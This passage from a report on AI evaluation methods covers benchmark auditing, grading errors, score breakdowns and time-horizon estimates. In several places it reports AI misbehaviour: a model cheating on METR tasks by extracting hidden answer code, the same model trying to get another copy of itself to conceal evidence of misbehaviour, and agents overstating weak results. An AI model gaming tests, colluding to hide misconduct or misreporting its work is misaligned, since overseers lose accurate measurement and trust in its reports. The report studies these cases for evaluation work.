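He also hid one task at a time and predicted the scores of the models that did best on it. His method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for one based on principal components. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The factors are also hard to name. The largest factor depends most on tasks such as counting objects, understanding dates and recommending films. An evaluator who called this mixture "basic reasoning" would risk creating a new jingle.

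### Can one index describe a system?

If most scores rise together, an evaluator may be tempted to replace all the categories with one number. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

Good evidence supports a general index. Kearns describes a study of 591 models in which Ilić and Gignac tried to fit separate abilities from a theory of human intelligence. They could not get an acceptable fit and instead found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. He also describes work by Ruan and colleagues on 77 models, where one component explained about 80% of the variation on seven benchmarks. That component and two smaller ones helped predict results on complex tasks outside those seven.

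Critics reply that such a factor describes differences between systems and doesn't show what any one system will fail at. Some, like Kearns, add that it may only reflect the systems' size. That objection is weaker, because size explained only about a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's factor, and even an index of size could be useful for prediction.

Both sides can be right, partly because a correlation doesn't measure how high the scores are. Suppose three systems score 75%, 85% and 95% on algebra and 25%, 35% and 45% on word problems. The correlation is 1, so one number is enough to rank the systems on both. But each system scores 50 points lower on word problems, so someone who expected equal scores would be badly wrong about all three.

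An index can allow for this by recording how hard each task is, but individual systems will still differ from what it predicts. Suppose scores on a task have a standard deviation of 20 points across systems and a correlation of 0.9 with the index. Among systems with the same index value, the standard deviation is

20 · √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 8.7 points

The index removes more than half of the spread. But if the remaining differences follow a normal curve, about one system in 20 will still score at least 17 points away from the value predicted from its index. With a correlation of 0.7, that margin grows to 28 points. Errors of this size are acceptable for tracking the progress of the whole field but may be too large for a company about to deploy one system.

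The mix of systems tested also matters. Kearns's sample runs from models with fewer than a billion parameters to models with more than 140 billion, and almost any test will separate the smallest from the largest. A few leading models with similar index values differ less in general ability, so their particular strengths and weaknesses account for more of the remaining differences between them.

To see which kind of difference dominates, an evaluator can split the score of system *j* on task *i* into four parts:

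xᵢⱼ = mᵢ + Lᵢgⱼ + sᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here m is the average score on the task, g is the system's general level, L is how strongly scores on the task depend on that level, s is the system's own lasting strength or weakness on the task, and e is chance. An evaluator can't separate s from e with one score per task, and needs results on at least two sets of fresh items for each task, from many systems of similar general level. Some of the tasks should lie outside the index. If a system falls short of its expected score on both sets, the weakness is probably real. The index is enough for most purposes if such weaknesses are small and rare, but users need separate scores if they are large and common.

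### When "AI research" comes apart

A category can also look sound because the available tests cover only some of its parts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tests of AI research require a system to improve a fixed metric, such as training speed, because software can score the result. Researchers also have to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would answer a question and recognise when an approach has failed.

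To test these parts too, Kirgis and colleagues used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out long tasks, running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and web access to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The agents could not look up the original findings, which were not yet public. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers, acting as conference reviewers.

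The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the researchers' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

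Finding flaws also did not reliably lead to fixing them. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of changing the research.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own developer's harness, and nearly all the same failures appeared. This makes it less likely that one model or harness caused them. But there were only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The original authors had also spent months on their questions, so the rejections don't show how a person would have done in six days.

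These results are enough reason not to infer research ability from engineering ability in these systems. They don't show that the two are separate factors, because good research judgement may be a harder task on the same scale. To find out, evaluators would need results from many more systems. If systems that are better at engineering also write better papers, one scale may be enough, but if engineering keeps improving while the papers don't, "AI research" needs at least two scores.

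## Checking the test items, the grading and the transcripts

The wholesaler in the last section started from the invented system's score of 45% on word problems. That score depends on an answer key and a program that compares each answer with the key, and either can be wrong. If the program rejected every answer with a currency sign, the score would be too low, and a longer test would make it more precise without correcting the error.

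*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. The recurring problems include annotation errors, poor documentation and contamination.

### Which way each fault pushes the score

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | The key has 42 but the right answer is 24 | Lowers it |
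| Unclear question | The question leaves out something the grader checks | Lowers it |
| Grader too strict | The grader rejects "$12.50" because the key has 12.5 | Lowers it |
| Grader too lenient | A program passes although it fixes only half of a bug | Raises it |
| Contamination | The model remembers the answer from its training data | Raises it |
| Unintended route | The model finds the hidden tests and writes code that satisfies only them | Raises it |

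A wrong answer key sometimes raises a model's score instead, because the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key or has memorised the published answers.

Faults can also cancel out. If a grader rejects ten correct answers and accepts ten wrong ones, the score is right but twenty of the grades are wrong. Anyone who uses those grades to find the system's weaknesses will treat ten correct answers as failures and miss ten real failures.

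### Auditing passes as well as failures

A developer who wants to know why a model failed will reread its failures, and will find only the mistakes that lowered its score. A fair audit has to cover both kinds of grade:

1. Draw one random sample from the passes and another from the failures.
2. Remove the grades and have two people decide separately whether each answer is right.
3. Measure how often the two agree, then have them settle their disagreements.
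4. Compare their verdicts with the original grades and correct the score.

Reviewers shouldn't see the grades, because someone who knows that an answer failed will tend to look for a reason. They should work out the correct answer themselves instead of trusting the answer key, and they need the transcript to see whether the system reached its answer in an unintended way.

Suppose the auditors of the invented test draw 30 of the 90 word problems that the system passed and 55 of the 110 that it failed. The two reviewers agree on 77 of these 85 answers, or 91%. Some of that agreement is luck. If each of them calls 38 of the answers right, they would agree on about 51% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

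κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.906 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.81

That is fairly close to the maximum of 1. A low value would suggest that the questions are ambiguous or the reviewers need clearer rules, and the auditors should fix the problem before they correct anything.

After settling their disagreements, the reviewers find that 3 of the 30 passes were really wrong and 11 of the 55 failures were really right. The estimated number of right answers among all 200 is

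90 × 27/30 + 110 × 11/55 = 81 + 22 = 103

The corrected score is therefore 51.5% instead of 45%. Because the auditors read only a sample, the true figure for these 200 items could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 57%. Reading only the failures would have raised the score to 56%, and reading only the passes would have cut it to 40.5%. The wholesaler still can't rely on the system for word problems, so in this case the correction doesn't change the decision.

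### Reusing the error rates

An evaluator who has audited one system may want to correct another system's score without a second audit. For this they need two properties of the grader. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that it passes, here 81/103 or 0.79. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 88/97 or 0.91. If θ is the true share of right answers, the share that passes is

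p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term counts right answers that pass and the second counts wrong answers that pass. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when a language model grades the test. For the invented system it gives 51.5% again. A second system that scored 60% with the same grader would have a corrected score of 73%. Its lead over the first would grow from 15 points to almost 22, because this grader's mistakes shrink every difference between systems to about 0.69 of its true size.

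The second correction holds only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for both systems. If the second system writes plain numbers, for example, the grader might pass 95% of its right answers. Its corrected score would then be 59%, and its lead would be less than 8 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers a method that avoids this assumption. It starts from human labels for each system's own answers and uses the automatic grades only to reduce noise. This method costs more because people have to label answers from every system.

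### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of coding ability for a time. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system must change the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, then removing the faulty ones.

Many faulty ones remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults:

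- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so correct solutions that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

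The error rate of the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%. OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed, and these include many of the faulty ones because any model will often fail a task with an unfair test. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. If one in ten of the remaining 362 tasks also had a fault, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 24%. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because those are mostly in tasks that models pass.

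OpenAI found contamination too. It used GPT-5 to prompt three other models for up to 15 turns about each task, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number. These results show that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but the test didn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

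Unfair tests and contamination can partly offset each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A model without that memory could have written an equally good fix and failed.

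OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before they saw the automated analysis, and counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is therefore a share of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% from the first audit.

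Leading models' scores on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these passes may be incomplete fixes that lenient tests let through. Others may come from contamination, which OpenAI found to be rarer than in SWE-bench Verified, or from lucky guesses about what the tests required. Broken tasks may therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it.

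OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models failed because of bad tests, but it also published evidence that its model had memorised answers. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

### How FrontierMath's error rate went from 5% to 42%

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and checked by mathematicians and run by Epoch AI. When experts reviewed a random subsample a second time for Epoch AI, they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June, after a human review.

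According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). Epoch corrected 135 of them and removed 12. The error rate was slightly lower among the 50 hardest problems (38%) than among the other 300 (43%).

The first sample was random, so it did not have the selection problem of the SWE-bench Verified audit. But a random sample gives a good estimate only if the reviewers can recognise errors. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so a reviewer who reads a solution without redoing it could easily miss a mistake. Such missed mistakes are a likely explanation for most of the difference, though Epoch may also have counted smaller errors the second time.

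Most of the errors seem to have made models look worse than they were. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The old scores were therefore mostly reliable for comparing models, but for many problems it would have been wrong to treat a missing point as evidence that AI could not do the mathematics.

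### What three transcripts showed

An audit of final answers can show that a grade is wrong, but often only the transcript shows why. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 82 tasks that a research intern might get, such as spotting invented data in a manuscript. An agent passed a task only if it passed every automatic check. The best combination of model and harness passed 68.3% of tasks. Agents that failed a task still passed between 52% and 66% of its checks on average, so many failures were partial. To find out what went wrong, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of transcripts from three tasks.

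The first task tested memory. The agent had to propose at least seven research ideas to a program that played a senior adviser, and it failed if two of its ideas fell into the same category. Claude Opus 4.7 failed with a harness called Hermes Agent because it proposed an idea from a category that the adviser had already ruled out. The same model passed with a simpler harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, where it first listed the forbidden categories and then kept track of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the harness caused the failure, since the model was the same. This is plausible, but they ran each task only once with each combination of model and harness, so chance could also explain the difference.

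The pass deserves as much suspicion as the failure. The adviser rejected ideas by looking for keywords. In the passing transcript, after the adviser ruled out a method called DoRA, the agent proposed DoRA again without using the keyword, and the program recorded this as a new idea. The task was supposed to test whether agents would avoid repeating rejected ideas in new words, but both agents repeated them.

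In the second task, a supervisor asked the agent to change an accuracy figure from 0.71 to 0.85 to fit a hypothesis. Kimi K2.6 left the figure alone and wrote, "I did not make this change", adding that altering the data would be scientific misconduct. The grader failed the response because it didn't contain a phrase such as "cannot" or "will not". The corrected grade would be a pass, but the transcript also shows that the model had planned to make the change until it opened the file. An evaluator assessing how reliably the model refuses such requests would need to know that too.

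The third task was to explain why a language model had started to repeat itself after a software update. Two agents gave nearly the same diagnosis, but only one passed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to style, because the grader looked for expressions such as "red herring", which the passing answer used. But the failing answer also broke off mid-sentence, before ruling out the other suspected causes or proposing a repair, both of which the task had asked for. A better grader might have credited the diagnosis but would still have had good reason to fail the answer.

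Transcripts can also show that a whole benchmark underestimates agents. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts from a test of airline customer service. They found that performance had been under-elicited by nearly 50% on a measure that counts a task only if the agent solves it on all five attempts. They add that a passing grade can hide dangerous actions the agent took during the task.

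### Eleven hours or 270

Reviewers who agree on what happened in a transcript may still disagree on how to score it. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

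| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the same transcripts can produce such different figures. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% (four out of six) if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it is under 20 hours by the first method and over 20 hours by the other two.

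Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly but found a quicker way. Leaving out the tasks where the model cheated is reasonable only if it would have done about as well on them as on the rest, and in METR's case this left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing grade, which is of little use to someone who needs working software.

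METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its tasks are also too short for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of that review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

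A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might recover some of the lost data.

### The cost of reading and the mistakes of readers

Wang and colleagues' main experiment produced 1,312 transcripts from 16 combinations of model and harness. At 15 minutes each, one person would need about eight working weeks to read them, and a second reader would double the hours. OpenAI's engineers made at least 1,430 separate reviews for SWE-bench Pro. Most evaluators can therefore read only a sample, or they have a model read everything first.

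Model reviewers miss faults, and they may miss some kinds more than others. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers found that lenient tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents and the researcher who checked their work found this in 4.1%. An evaluator who relied on the agents would correct too few of these faults, which raise scores. Human reviewers make mistakes too, as when people in Zhou and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers.

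Before using a model as a reviewer, an evaluator should compare its verdicts with people's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with GPT-5.4, which had to decide whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which is accurate enough for the correction formula to work well. The researchers then applied these error rates to 65,704 pairs, and they acknowledge that this assumes the rates stay the same across those pairs.

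The formula is much less useful with a weak reviewer. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that checked conversations between customers and AI agents detected only about a fifth of the kinds of error present. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the formula's denominator is at most 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of at least five points in the corrected rate. If such a reviewer reports no errors, the formula can't recover the true rate, and the evaluator needs human labels to find out whether the conversations contained errors.

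A transcript is also only as informative as what the model writes in it. OpenAI told METR about incidents where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these attempts, and that the company does not train its models against their written reasoning, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions. If later models showed far less of this behaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

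When a model chooses which cases people read, people should also read a random sample of the rest. OpenAI's engineers saw only the 286 SWE-bench Pro tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit can't show how many of the other 445 are broken.

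## Taking a summary score apart

A summary score can mislead even when every grade behind it is right, because an average may combine results that have little in common. The evaluator of the invented test can check for this without new data. They sort the 1,000 items by kind, count the right answers of each kind, and put an interval around each percentage. For a share *a* of *n* items, an approximate 95% interval is

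a ± 1.96 · √(a(1 − a) / n)

| Kind of item | Right answers | Score | Right answers expected at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 760 of 800 | 95%, give or take 1.5 points | 680 |
| Word problems | 90 of 200 | 45%, give or take 7 points | 170 |

These are the original grades. The audit in the previous section would raise the word-problem score to 51.5%, which would not change the conclusions here.

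The last column tests whether the system has one success rate for all of mathematics. If it had an 85% chance of solving each item, it would solve an average of 170 out of 200 word problems, with a standard deviation of √(200 · 0.85 · 0.15), or about 5. It actually solved 90, which is about 16 standard deviations lower. Chance alone would produce a result even 5 standard deviations too low less than once in 100,000 tests. This comparison shows that no single rate fits, whereas testing more items of the same mix would only make evaluators more confident in a single rate.

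The formula treats every item as separate evidence. If 50 of the word problems are the same puzzle about trains with different numbers, they give the evaluator less information than 50 different problems would, so the interval should be wider. METR's software tasks have this problem because they fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. In a March analysis of its methods, METR (2026) gives less weight to each task in a large family and calculates its intervals by resampling whole families as well as single tasks.

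### Weighting the parts for the intended work

The 85% is an average for a test with four algebra items to every word problem. Suppose that four fifths of the wholesaler's work resembles the word problems and one fifth resembles the algebra. The evaluator multiplies each score by its share of the work and adds the results:

0.2 · 95% + 0.8 · 45% = 55%

The same answers now predict a score 30 points lower. The margin of error also grows, from about 1.8 points to 5.5, because most of the estimate depends on only 200 word problems. Adding 600 more would reduce the margin to about 2.8 points, while adding 600 algebra items would hardly change it.

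Reweighting corrects only for the mix of item types listed in the breakdown. If customers' emails are longer and messier than the word problems on the test, the 45% may be too high for those emails, and no choice of weights will fix that.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured how evenly 36 open models performed across the parts of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They first sorted each benchmark's questions into groups to which a model responded in similar ways. If group *i* makes up a share wᵢ of the benchmark, and the model scores aᵢ on it compared with an average of μ, the group gets a value

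pᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

where b controls how quickly this value shrinks as the group's score moves away from the average. The values add up to 1. The researchers' measure for *k* groups, which they call harmony, is

H = −(1/log k) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Harmony equals 1 when all groups have the same size and the same score, and it approaches 0 when one group dominates. In the invented test, it is 0.39. A system that solved 85% of both kinds of item would still get only 0.72, because four fifths of the items are algebra. A low value can therefore result from uneven performance or from an uneven mix of items, and the evaluator needs the separate scores to tell which.

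Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed items that were too similar to others. Scores on benchmarks with high harmony barely moved, while scores on benchmarks with low harmony, such as PubMedQA (questions about medical research), often changed significantly. But the researchers removed more items from the low-harmony benchmarks, which could by itself explain part of the difference.

### When the better system has the lower average

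Suppose two systems take tests with different mixes of easy and hard items.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 190 of 200 (95%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |
| System B | 720 of 800 (90%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 810 of 1,000 (81%) |

System A scores five points higher than System B on both easy and hard items, but 22 points lower overall, because B was tested on a larger share of easy items. With A's mix of items, B would have scored 54%, which is 27 points lower than its actual score. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), Edward Simpson proposed studying it in 1951, and Blyth named it in 1972.

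The reversal can't happen if both systems answer the same items and every item counts equally for both, because a system that does better in every group then has the better average too. It can happen when the systems face different items, as they usually do in everyday use. People give harder work to a system they trust, so a company that compares success rates from its own records may find that its better system fails more often.

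Published results for the same benchmark can also cover different items. OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from several applications. *CUAWright* (2026) reports 67.9% for a new harness with GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.2 points above the official result for that model. The new score leaves out three tasks that the researchers could not run reliably. Even if the harness had scored zero on all three, its average over 108 tasks would have been 66.0%, still 3.3 points above the official result. The missing tasks therefore can't explain why the harness scored higher, though other differences between the two runs might.

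The uncertainty is much greater when more tasks are missing. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses the 82 tasks that work offline. A system that averages 70% on those could have any average from 53% to 77% on the full set. *RSIAgent* tests its baseline on the same 82 tasks, so its own comparison avoids this problem, but a reader who compared its scores with full-set results would reintroduce it. Sometimes a reader can't check which tasks a score covers. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) notes that the developer MiniMax published a score of 70.6% for Claude Opus 5 without identifying the tasks, while the official average on the full set is 68.3%.

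A benchmark can also change between two tests. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection of software tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. It attributes the resulting changes in its estimates mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise. An evaluator who compared one model's old estimate with another model's new one would mistake those changes for a difference between the models.

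None of these comparisons is known to be a reversal. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) shows a milder effect, in which pooling hides a difference. The study tested whether training a language model to be fairer about one attribute makes it less fair about others. The researchers found no such effect when they pooled all the questions, but separating the questions by context revealed significant declines on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

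### Full credit, partial credit and thresholds

A score also depends on what the evaluator counts as success. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) checks each task at an average of 27 points, such as whether the claim has the right amount and the right receipts. Each task gets a score s between 0 and 1, and the benchmark reports two results for N tasks:

partial credit = 100 · Σ sᵢ / N

full credit = 100 · (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

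Claude Opus 4.8 got 20.6% with full credit and 54.8% with partial credit in the same test. OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that is partial credit on only the offline tasks, so the 52-point gap between it and Opus 4.8's full-credit score overstates the difference between the models. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got 31.5% with full credit and 68.8% with partial credit on the full set. GPT-6 Astra is therefore ahead by about 11 points with full credit and 14 with partial credit. These differences are approximate because the harness and the version of the benchmark also changed.

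The scoring rule can also change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit (49.5% against 48.9%). A company that wants finished work without supervision should care about the completion rate. If an employee will check and complete every task, partial credit may be more useful, provided the checkpoints reflect how much work remains.

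These results come from runs of up to 500 steps per task. With a limit of 150 steps, *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 13.0% again but Claude Opus 4.7 at 4.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it could take only one action per step, so a limit of 150 would cut off much of its work. The shorter limit is a fair test for someone who needs quick results, but the 4.6% does not measure the most the model can do.

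METR's time horizons depend on a threshold in a similar way. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours and 49 minutes. For success 80% of the time, the length falls to 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both figures come from the same model and the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results,

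P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns any number into a probability. Setting P to 80% gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

The two published horizons imply that β is about 0.58, so the curve predicts success on about 71% of one-hour tasks. Someone who heard only the "nearly five hours" figure might expect a much higher success rate.

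Because h and β determine the whole curve, the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. In notes on the method's limitations from METR (2026), one of the researchers behind it warns that better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. In its March analysis, METR tested the opposite case by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to successes on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. This happened because removing the odd failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve much steeper. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

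Breaking the results down by task length can show where a curve fits badly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, give or take 15 points, but had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. The model solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

The threshold can also affect which model ranks first. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, far shorter than Claude Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon of 32 minutes was slightly longer than Claude Opus 4.5's. Neither ranking is secure, because the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon alone runs from 1 hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

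### What a point is worth

Suppose a new version of the invented system scores 89% instead of 85%. It may now solve every algebra item instead of 95% of them, or it may solve 65% of the word problems instead of 45%. Either change adds four points to the test score. For the wholesaler, whose work is mostly word problems, the first change raises accuracy by one point and the second by 16.

Equal gains in score can also require different amounts of improvement, depending on how the benchmark's makers chose the items. If 60 problems on a test all need the same trick, a system that learns the trick gains far more points than one that learns a harder method needed for only five problems. A sudden jump in the score may therefore be due more to the choice of items than to rapid progress.

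Gains near the top of the scale are often harder to make. A system that goes from 50% to 55% makes a tenth fewer errors, while one that goes from 94% to 99% makes five sixths fewer. Under the simplest version of item response theory, with equally difficult items, the second gain requires about nine times the increase in ability that the first does. That ratio depends on the theory, but treating all percentage points as equal is also an assumption.

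Giving credit only for fully completed tasks can exaggerate differences further, making a small gain in reliability look like a breakthrough. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints and a system passes each one independently with the same probability. At 95% per checkpoint, it will complete the task 25% of the time, and at 99%, 76% of the time. Real checkpoints are not independent. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 54.8% of them and completed a fifth of the tasks, but a system that passed checkpoints independently at that rate would almost never complete one.

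Time horizons have a more natural unit because an hour of human work means something outside the test. Even so, METR cautions in its notes that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work people can automate, because a system may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. A horizon measured on one kind of work also doesn't carry over to other kinds. In a follow-up study that METR describes, horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

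### Looking for weak spots without inventing them

An evaluator who splits a score in enough ways will eventually find a group with a very low result, even if the system has no weak spots. Suppose a system has an 85% chance of solving any item, and the test has ten items on each of 100 topics. The chance of five or fewer right answers on any one topic is about 1%, but the chance of this happening on at least one of the 100 topics is 63%. The evaluator could easily report that the system "struggles with ratios" when the low score on that topic was due to chance.

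To avoid this, evaluators should choose the groups before seeing the results, based on the intended use or on a theory of what makes items hard. They should also define the groups by features of the items, not by what the system did. If they grouped items by the length of the system's answer, for example, two systems could have different items in the "long answer" group, and Simpson's paradox could arise again.

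*The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) describes how someone who has separate results for two drugs and wants the losing drug to win can look for a way to divide the data that reverses the result, then invent a description for the groups. According to the paper, a breakdown can be legitimate when the data really came from two sources. If two AI systems answered the same items, no division could make the loser win in every group, but its developer could still advertise only the groups where it won.

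The next step is to correct for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% limit for a false alarm by the number of groups. With 100 topics, the limit for each one is 0.05%, so only topics with three or fewer right answers out of ten would count as weak. Most real weaknesses would then go unnoticed. A topic with a true success rate of 50% would count as weak only 17% of the time. The difference between algebra and word problems would pass easily, but few differences are that large.

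The evaluator can address this by using the first results only to pick the five worst topics, then writing 50 new items for each. The system should solve about 25 of the 50 on a topic with a true rate of 50%, compared with 42 or 43 on a topic with a true rate of 85%. The correction now has to cover only five comparisons. The evaluator should estimate the success rate from the new items alone, because the first scores on these topics were probably low partly by chance.

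A single task can greatly change the average score for a small group of tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* describes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as having opposite strengths. GPT-5.5 earned more partial credit on tasks that require visual precision (51.2% against 43.9%), while Claude Opus 4.7 did better on tasks that require stopping to ask the user at the right time (52.0% against 43.1%). There are 45 visual precision tasks but only six that require stopping to ask. If a model went from complete failure to complete success on one of those six, its average for the group would rise by almost 17 points, nearly twice the 8.9-point difference between the models.

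A real difference between groups may also have more than one explanation. METR found that leaving out the tasks it had made public cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, although the drop looks like contamination. Nearly all the improvement over the previous model on the public tasks came from a few that involve optimising AI software, and the model seems to be unusually good at such work. METR takes the result mainly as a sign of how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

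### Whether separate scores help people find faults

A breakdown is useful only if it leads people to better conclusions. *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo's 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, examines this for systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. If retrieval has a quality of 0.9 and writing 0.5, or the other way round, the average is 0.7, so an engineer can't tell from it which part to fix. Guo proves that when a system has two or more stages, no single continuous score can identify the quality of every stage, and that at least as many scores as stages are needed.

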